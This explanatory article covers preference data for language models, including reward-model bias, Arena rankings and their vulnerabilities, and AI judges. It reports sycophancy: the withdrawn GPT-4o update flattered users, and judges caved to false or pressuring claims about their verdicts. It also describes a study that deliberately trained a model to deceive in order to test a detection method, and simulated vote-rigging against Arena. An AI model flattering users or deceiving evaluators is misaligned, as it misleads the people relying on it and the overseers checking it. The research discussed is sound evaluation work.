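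Raters and reward models can also favour agreement with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested a reward model used for Claude 2 on replies to users who held common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. The correction gave no explanation, so this result could partly reflect a preference for detail. When the truthful reply explained the mistake, the model usually scored it higher, but for the most difficult misconceptions it still scored the reply that agreed with the user higher 45% of the time.

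### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward had probably weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

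The ratings came from so many people that random clicks would have had little effect on the average. But many users may have liked the same thing, and averaging would not remove a shared preference. A thumbs-up records how an answer felt at the time, and someone who has just been told that their business plan is brilliant may not find out for months that it isn't. OpenAI had said in an earlier post that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

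OpenAI released the new model after its standard evaluations looked good and a small group of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the numbers. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery, and it promised to add one that did.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and thought each change might have contributed to the flattery. The episode therefore doesn't show how much of the flattery came from user ratings.

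### Reducing a shared bias

If developers know what the bias is, they can include it in the model. For length, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma\,(\text{length of } A - \text{length of } B)\big)$$

Training estimates $\gamma$ along with the scores, and the developer then ranks answers by the scores alone. Some public leaderboards adjust for style in a similar way. But $\gamma$ also includes any real benefit of extra detail. If longer answers in the data are more complete, removing the effect of length will push the model towards answers that leave things out.

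*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reduces such biases without needing a list of them. It adds training pairs in which one answer was written for the prompt and the other for a different prompt. The relevant answer is always labelled the winner, even if the other is longer or better formatted, so features unrelated to the prompt become less useful for predicting the winner. This raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. A language model trained with this reward model won 52.5% of comparisons on a benchmark that adjusts for length, up from 33.5%.

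That approach works better against biases towards length and formatting than against a bias towards flattery. An answer that praises the user's business plan is relevant to the prompt, so it would beat an off-topic answer, and the added pairs would not discourage the praise. To correct the bias towards flattery, developers need comparisons in which the rater knows whether the plan is any good.

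## What happens when anyone can vote?

Arena, a public website that ranks AI models, is the largest current example of crowdsourced preference judgement. It collects votes from the people who asked the questions, who are often the best judges of whether an answer helped. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B" until the visitor votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how visitors can continue the conversation before voting. They can vote for either model, declare a tie or mark both answers as bad.

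Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at UC Berkeley. It later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. The first leaderboard, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), covered about a week of votes. By early 2024 the site had more than 240,000 votes, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, over 10 million visitors a month and annualised revenue above $100 million. The revenue comes from selling AI laboratories and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*), so Arena's customers include companies in the industry it ranks.

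To produce the ranking, Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side. It then stretches the scores so that a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the scores of two models, the chance that A wins is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51.4% of the time.

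### Voters who write their own questions

Arena's voters know what their own questions mean, while players of Picture This had to guess what a stranger meant by "jaguar". Arena's voters also aren't rewarded for agreeing with anyone, so people with unusual tastes have no reason to hide them. But voters aren't rewarded for reading carefully either, and Arena can't add check questions with known answers, because the voters write the questions.

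Usually only one person judges a given pair of answers, so the votes don't show how often voters agree. If one model beats another 60% of the time, the public may be divided, with 60% of people preferring its answer on any given prompt. Or each model may be better at different things, with everyone preferring the first model's answers on 60% of prompts and the second model's on the rest.

Angelopoulos compares Arena to a democracy and writes that "voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people". An election has a list of eligible voters, but Arena's voters are whoever chooses to take part. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that its users are disproportionately software developers. One set of 33,000 Arena conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes over time, and the share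 in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

Arena's scores only compare models with one another, so they can't show whether voters are satisfied. Picture This used its neutral picture for this purpose, but the Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses has no separate outcome for "both are bad". If voters became harder to please and marked every model down equally, the leaderboard wouldn't change.

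### Early checks against experts

Researchers can measure agreement by giving several people the same answers to judge. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to the 80 questions in a test called MT-bench. The raters agreed with one another more than 80% of the time, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*. Chiang and colleagues later reported that the public's votes on Chatbot Arena were "in good agreement" with those of expert raters.

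These checks were reassuring at the time, but models were easier to tell apart then. The six on MT-bench ranged from GPT-4 to the far weaker LLaMA-13B. People agree less often when answers are similar, so the early figures probably overstate how often voters and experts would agree about the leading models of 2026.

### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change first place. In an older set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to move one version of GPT-4 ahead of another into first place. In both of those votes, the version originally in second place had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

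They ran the same check on other rankings, including two from sport:

| Ranking | Source of results | Removals needed | Share of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | Public votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Public votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
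| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is sturdier because it has expert raters and carefully written questions. The raters can't be the main reason, because MT-bench was nearly as sturdy when a language model judged the answers. MT-bench also has only six models, some of them far apart in score. The basketball result shows that a ranking can be fragile at the top without any careless voters.

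The two votes could decide first place only because the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, as a rough calculation shows. If a model has 3,000 votes, all against evenly matched opponents, removing one loss raises its score by about 0.12 points. Removing a more surprising loss, in a match the formula gave the model a 91% chance of winning, adds about 0.21 points. Two such removals add about 0.4 points, which is the difference between winning 50% of the time and winning 50.06%.

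The result means that the order of the top two models may be no evidence of which one people prefer. Even a gap of 14 points corresponds to only a 52–48 preference, which takes thousands of direct comparisons to detect reliably. But removing two votes at random would almost never have changed the order, so the result doesn't mean that the whole leaderboard is unreliable.

In November 2025, Arena began to show a range of possible ranks beside each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of its own. If three models have intervals of 1492–1508, 1487–1503 and 1475–1485, the first two could each be first or second, and the last is third. This range is a much fairer summary than a single number, though Huang and colleagues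 found that removing a small share of votes could also change which model was the sole leader in rankings based on intervals.

Harder questions may separate models better. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a leaderboard that uses only expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. But with that few votes, the margins of error are about four times as wide, so the gaps between models would have to grow by the same factor for the ranking to be equally certain.

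### Adding votes on purpose

Close scores also make a ranking easier to rig. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. Hundreds of dishonest votes could raise a model's rank. In one demonstration, rigging moved a small model up 15 places, compared with one place from about 27,000 ordinary votes.

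The 1.7 million votes average about 26,000 per model. With that many votes, 300 extra wins would raise a model's score by only about four points, but that matters where many models have nearly the same score. A new model's score is easier to shift, because Arena may list the model after as few as 1,000 votes.

Careless votes can also change models' rankings. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 case study by Zhao and others in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

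After the researchers warned Arena in September 2024, they kept their experiments off the live site. LMArena (2025) listed the site's defences in a policy dated 27 May 2025. Software screens out bots at every chat and vote, the site limits daily votes from each internet address, and other checks look for malicious users. Staff also wait before publishing results so they can fix problems by hand. LMArena planned to add statistical checks and optional logins. Min and colleagues tested several defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones. A high rank is valuable publicity, which gives people a much stronger motive to cheat than the chance to win a T-shirt, but none of this shows that anyone has rigged the real leaderboard.

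### Private tests and unequal data

A developer can also gain an advantage without any false votes. Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million Arena votes and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model under false names, then published only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 such versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies.

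Choosing the best of several scores helps a developer in two ways. First, luck is likely to inflate the highest score. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high on average. Second, some versions really are more popular, and the developer can find them by testing.

The two sides disagreed about the size of the gain. The paper by Singh and colleagues gives two different results from simulation, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and that the real gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in. Arena's figure is plausible if the gain comes from luck alone, but a gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require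 real differences between them, with a standard deviation of about 65 points.

Arena argues that helping developers find their best version is good. That is reasonable if voters' choices are a good guide to quality and every developer has the same opportunity. New votes will remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but any advantage from fitting the model to Arena's voters will remain.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but anyone who can discard the lower score benefits from the noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, but their margins also overlapped, so the 38-point gap isn't firm evidence that voters preferred one version to the other.

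The dispute over data is partly about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while fully open-source models together had received 8.9%. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9%. The paper counted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, separately at 29.7%. Adding these to the fully open-source models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

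To test whether Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a language model with 7 billion parameters, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena. On ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a Llama model. On a general knowledge test, the two copies trained on Arena data scored slightly lower than the one without it. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and that a language model judges the answers, so the result doesn't measure gains on the live site. This limits how far the numbers apply, but the experiment is still good evidence that Arena data teaches a model to handle Arena-like prompts. Some prompts are also repeated exactly, as 7.3% of those that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024 appeared again in January.

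The release of Llama 4 had already shown that a leaderboard entry could mislead. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025), and then added the publicly available version.

### What Arena changed

LMArena denied having a secret policy and pointed to rules it had published in March 2024. But it also promised to state explicitly that all developers could test several versions before release, and did so in its May 2025 policy. Under that policy, if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, the released model's score was marked provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised a public list of retired models, and said it would publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July.

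Under Arena's newest policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every model that a developer tested anonymously has a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive, which is stricter than before. But Arena now promises less about sharing data, saying only that it releases "a fraction" of what it collects.

The policy leaves out two larger changes that Singh and colleagues had asked for: publishing the score of every version tested, and setting a strict limit on private versions, such as three at a time. Developers can still test as many versions as Arena has room for, and they receive the results privately.

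Arena also reweights votes to correct for showing some models more often than others, but this can't correct for questions that nobody asked while a model was on the site. If a model that is good at Russian is retired before Russian prompts become common, its score will stay too low.

### Adjusting for style

Voters, like paid raters, may favour long or heavily formatted answers. LMArena lists style control among the statistical methods it works on. The usual approach extends the length correction described earlier by adding a term to the regression for each feature of style, such as the difference in length or in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The regression can separate the effect of style from the model's other qualities because a model's answers vary in style. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than its opponent's, the regression attributes some of its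 wins to length.

Adjusting for length can change how models rank. Suppose A writes long answers, while B and C write short ones. A beats B in 60% of votes and C beats B in 55%, so A scores 70 points above B and C scores 35 points above B. If A's extra length would win 57% of votes between otherwise equal answers, length accounts for 49 points of A's lead over B. After the adjustment, A is only 21 points ahead of B, while C is still 35 points ahead and now ranks first.

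The adjusted scores estimate which model people would prefer if all the models wrote in the same style. They don't change the votes, so a developer who trains on the raw data will still teach a model to write long answers. The adjustment also corrects only for measured features, so if voters like flattery and nobody measures it, flattery still raises a model's score. If a model writes its longest answers on its strongest subjects, the regression may attribute wins to length when they came from knowledge.

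### Training on users' choices

Ordinary chatbot users supply similar votes. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers to the same request and asks which one the user prefers. These choices cost the developer very little, and users know what they wanted, but many may click either answer just to get on with their work. Cai and Li (2025) note in *Users as Annotators* that the usual checks don't work here, because a developer can't choose the questions or make users judge the same pair twice.

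Their solution is to have a stronger model write one answer and a weaker model the other. Someone who reads carefully should prefer the stronger model's answers more often, while someone who clicks at random will choose each model half the time. If careful users choose the stronger model with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

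For example, if $\mu$ is 70%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.5 picks it 60% of the time. The developer estimates each user's attentiveness with an algorithm similar to Dawid and Skene's, then trains only on choices from attentive users. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the trained models.

When $\mu$ is 70%, the check needs about 40 choices from each person to distinguish a fully attentive user from a random clicker about 90% of the time. If the models are closer and $\mu$ is 60%, it needs about 160. A wider gap between the models makes the check easier, but a developer then learns less from the comparisons about the fine differences that may matter to them.

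The developer also has to know $\mu$. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if $\mu$ is 60%, or barely attentive if $\mu$ is 100%. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples to estimate it. With fifty examples, if the true figure is 60%, the estimate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Such an error changes every user's estimated attentiveness but not their ranking, so the developer could still keep the most attentive half.

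A more serious problem is that the main version of the method assumes $\mu$ is the same for everyone. Someone who asks only for simple recipes may find both models equally good, and will then look careless even if they read every word. So will someone who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers. If the stronger model also flatters people more, users who consistently choose flattery will pass the check.

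## Can AI judges replace human raters?

A developer who can't get enough careful choices from people can ask a language model to choose instead. This model, called an LLM judge, typically receives a prompt, two answers and some criteria, and outputs "A", "B" or "tie". Developers use these verdicts much as they use human ones, to rank models, pick the best of several answers and train reward models. They also use LLM judges to check existing human labels.

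The main attraction of AI judges is their low cost. Feng and colleagues calculate that their test of judges, which takes 19,500 comparisons, costs less than $7 and finishes within an hour. From published rates for human labelling, they estimate that people would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days. That is the time for one person working around the clock, so a team of a hundred could finish in three working days, but hiring more people wouldn't lower the price.

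### Repeatable, but not necessarily right

Judges can also give very repeatable scores that don't match people's closely. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 answers three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. One gave the same score all three times for 97% of answers and the other for 92%, but their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average scores of nine people. Both models are old, so the low correlations are a poor guide to current judges. Still, repeatability doesn't establish agreement with people, since a program that gave every answer 50 would be perfectly repeatable.

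Swapping the order of two answers is a harder test of consistency. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the steadiest of the 13 judges that Feng and colleagues tested, gave conflicting verdicts on 7% of pairs when the answers varied widely in quality, and on 25% when they were similar. For GPT-5-Chat, the figures were 14% and 44%. When different people judged the two orders, their verdicts conflicted on 15% and 33% of pairs, but these figures include differences of opinion as well as any effect of order.

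The less consistent judges also made more mistakes on questions with known answers (rank correlation 0.89 across the 13 models). Consistency checks are therefore useful for rejecting bad judges, but passing them doesn't show that a judge is good, because a judge with a consistent bias would also pass.

### Agreement between people and judges

*Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) compared two AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, with two human researchers. All four assessed AI-written research proposals for qualities such as novelty and clarity, giving 150 comparisons. The two AI judges agreed with each other 82% of the time, and the two researchers agreed 44% of the time. A researcher and an AI judge agreed 64% to 65% of the time.

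Most disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. One of the two people called ties in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the quality being judged, while the other person and both judges never exceeded 17%. Raters rarely made opposite choices. The two judges did so in 7% of comparisons, the two people in 10%, and a person and a judge in 7% to 10%. The 150 comparisons covered only ten research topics, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

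*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) found a similar order with 175 pairs of conversations. Two people agreed 47% of the time, a person and a judge 59%, and two judges 74%. Leaving out ties raised agreement to 65% between people and 76% between a person and a judge.

An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another because it is more consistent, even if it has no special insight. Suppose each person picks the group's usual favourite 75% of the time and the judge always picks it. Two people then agree on 62.5% of pairs, while a person and the judge agree on 75%. The numbers are the same if people pick the longer answer 75% of the time and the judge always picks it. We therefore can't tell from high agreement alone whether a judge has learned what people value or has learned their bias.

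Agreement also depends heavily on the task. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a judge matched the majority of human raters on 81% of comparisons of replies for dementia care. Kappa was 0.78 when one system was clearly better and 0.43 when the systems were close. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed only 56% of the time about which argument was more persuasive, but a judge matched their majority 72% of the time. Judges did badly in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), which compared replies to hateful posts. Their highest kappa with people was 0.25 for coherence and 0.04 for suitability, though the judges were older open models.

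The case for replacing human raters with AI judges is stronger when the task is to apply written rules. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) did yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies and gave the same tasks to 13 language models and 165 crowdworkers. On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, and those models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. Crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

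People and models also struggled with the same texts. When two of the researchers agreed on a label, the models matched the third about 80% to 90% of the time, but when the two disagreed, this fell to about 65%. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguity causes much of the disagreement, and that a human label shouldn't automatically overrule a model's. Their comparison may favour the models slightly, because GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, helped draft the rules. The task was also to apply a definition, so the results are weaker evidence that AI judges can replace people on matters of taste.

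### Nine judges, two votes

Two AI judges may agree because they are both right or because they make the same mistakes. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, point out that judges may have learned from overlapping texts and similar human preferences. If several models learned raters' preference for long answers, a panel of those models will share it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect with nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

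$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Kohli estimates that the majority vote of the nine judges would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would be expected to be wrong on about 0.02%. The Dawid–Skene algorithm did slightly worse than a simple majority, at 70.7%, because it also assumes independent errors. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation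 to 0.46.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the correlation was also high, at 0.44, on pairs of chatbot answers with a benchmark label for the better one. On these pairs, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and the best single judge 95.5%. Kohli tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may share more or fewer errors.

A panel of AI judges can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts for labelling e-commerce data outperformed each of its members, even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. A panel also offers some protection against choosing a bad judge when a developer has no gold labels to identify the best one.

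### Telling a judge that it chose the other answer

Wu tried a version of the swapped-choice experiment on 15 language models. Each model compared two chatbot answers and explained its choice. Wu then replied as if the model had chosen the other answer, with a message such as "Great, so you preferred Response A". Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

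The model didn't need to remember a preference to correct the mistake, because its first reply was still in the conversation. When Wu asked for only a letter in that first reply, without reasons, the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it, but six still almost never did.

Explicit pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly told the models which answer they had chosen, but said that the other was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the 13 models that Wu tested correctly, the median model changed its verdict 91% of the time. Wu gave an opinion without any argument for it, though changing a verdict can be sensible when two answers are close.

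The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the rates may not hold for the models of late 2026. Nobody argues with a judge in ordinary labelling, so the result is more worrying for systems in which judges debate before deciding. When Feng and colleagues had copies of a small Qwen model debate, conflicting verdicts on easy pairs rose from 13% to 33%. With a larger Qwen model, debate made verdicts less consistent on easy pairs but more consistent on hard ones. Panels whose members voted without debating were slightly more consistent than their best member.

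### Finding the verdicts to doubt

Since even a unanimous panel can be wrong, Ba and colleagues estimate how risky each verdict is. They take the probability $p$ that a judge gives to the first answer being better, and model its log-odds as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \text{noise}$$

Here $q_i$ is the panel's shared preference on item $i$, $a_j$ is how strongly judge $j$ responds to it, and $b_j$ is the judge's general leaning. When the conditions change, such as by swapping the answers or using stricter instructions, $\delta_c$ is the effect on the whole panel and $\kappa_{jc}$ is the effect specific to judge $j$. If the first two terms add up to 2 and a swap subtracts 1.5, the judge's probability falls from 88% to 62%.

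A verdict gets a high risk score if the panel's preference is weak, if judges' probabilities are uncertain or conflict with what the rest of the panel would predict, or if changing the conditions shifts the result. In one example, every judge chose the same answer to an Arena prompt, but the human voter had chosen the other. The model flagged this verdict because it was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers.

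Across five benchmarks, panels were wrong on an average of 27% of items. Among the half with the lowest risk scores, the error rate was 14.7%. Choosing the half by a much simpler measure, how far the panel's average probability was from 50%, gave an error rate of 17.4%, so the extra modelling helped modestly. The method needs no gold labels, but without them it gives a low risk score to mistakes that all the judges make confidently under every condition.

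### Peer prediction for language models

Another approach avoids asking a judge which answer is better. In January 2026, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their reports predict other people's. Several models answer a question. A separate model, which the researchers call the expert although it may be very weak, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after seeing another's. If $A_s$ is the answer to be scored and $A_t$ is the answer to be predicted, the score is

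$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

If seeing $A_s$ raises the expert's probability for $A_t$ from 10% to 40%, the score is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The score is zero if $A_s$ leaves the probability unchanged and negative if $A_s$ lowers it.

The basic theorem assumes that all the models, including the expert, share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Honest answers are then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher average reward. But models trained on different data could easily have different beliefs. A second theorem therefore allows beliefs to differ by a limited amount, provided they are drawn independently from one population. With enough participants and experts, a model can gain only a little by lying, because a lie designed to exploit one expert's beliefs won't work on most of the others.

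"Enough" can be a lot. Let $V$ be the sum of two limits, one on how informative an answer can be about another answer and one on how far beliefs can differ. If there are $k$ possible answers, the theorem requires at least

$$\frac{16V}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{V}{\epsilon} + \frac{k}{\delta}\right)$$

participants and as many experts. Here $\epsilon$ is the most that lying can gain and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With $V = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and four possible answers, the formula gives about 1,500 of each. The researchers' training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its results are evidence that the method can work outside the conditions of the proof.

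For that experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers. They then used DPO to train it towards answers with high peer-prediction scores and away from those with low ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters restored less. In a separate test, ordinary judges did worse than guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

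Only one of the four participants in the training experiment was told to deceive, and Qiu and colleagues leave open what happens if models collude. An honest answer can also be wrong. If most models share a misconception, stating it helps to predict their answers and so earns a good score. The questions in these experiments had correct answers, so the results don't show that the method would work for preferences.

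### Raters who ask a chatbot

People hired to provide human judgements may pass the work to a language model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used one to summarise abstracts. A follow-up the same year estimated the rate at about 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copying and pasting, cut that rate by about half. These early figures are for writing tasks. Using a model may save less effort when workers only have to click on one of two answers, but models have since become much better and easier to use.

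An AI judge can look better than it is if raters secretly copy its answers. Suppose people agree with one another on 65% of pairs, and with the judge equally often, but 30% of raters submit the judge's answers as their own. Measured agreement between raters and the judge rises to 0.7 × 65% + 30% = 75.5%, while agreement between two raters rises only to 68%. The judge then appears to match people better than they match one another.

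Nakamura and colleagues disabled copy-paste and screened for bots. Their crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less than recent models did, which suggests that few workers were copying answers from a good model.

### Using people where they help most

A developer can let AI judges handle the easy items and send the hard ones to people. Disagreement between judges is a reasonable guide to which items are hard. In the *Persona-Guided* study, judges agreed with people on 76% of untied comparisons overall, and on 83% of those where the two judges reached the same verdict. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), which compared corrections of grammatical errors, three judges matched the human consensus on 77.4% of pairs when they were unanimous (about 24 of 31) and 57.9% when they were split (about 11 of 19). With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance.

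The items that divide AI judges also tend to divide people, so one person's answer won't settle them. Nakamura and colleagues recommend using these items to improve the instructions. When they clarified one vague set of instructions, the alpha for their own labels rose from 0.27 to 0.64, though they were relabelling texts they had already seen. For texts that remain ambiguous, they report a range. If 60% of texts are clearly positive and 10% could go either way, the share of positive texts is between 60% and 70%.

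Checking only the disputed items would miss the errors that judges share, so people also need to label a random sample of all the items. The sample can then correct the judges' overall result:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{AI average on all items} + \text{average of (human − AI) on the sample}$$

Suppose an AI judge compares 10,000 pairs of answers and prefers model A's in 62% of them. People then rate a random 400 of those pairs and choose A six percentage points less often than the judge did on the same 400. Subtracting that difference from 62% gives a corrected figure of 56%. Nakamura and colleagues use the same kind of correction to estimate how many texts are ambiguous.

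Even with 10,000 labels from the judge, the saving in human work is limited. If the judge and the people agree on 80% of the sample, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 500 human labels without a judge. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that no such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

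The correction is better suited to evaluation than to training, because it fixes the average without showing which of the 10,000 labels are wrong. It also treats the human judgements as the standard, so if people in the sample prefer flattering answers and the judge doesn't, the corrected average will include that preference.
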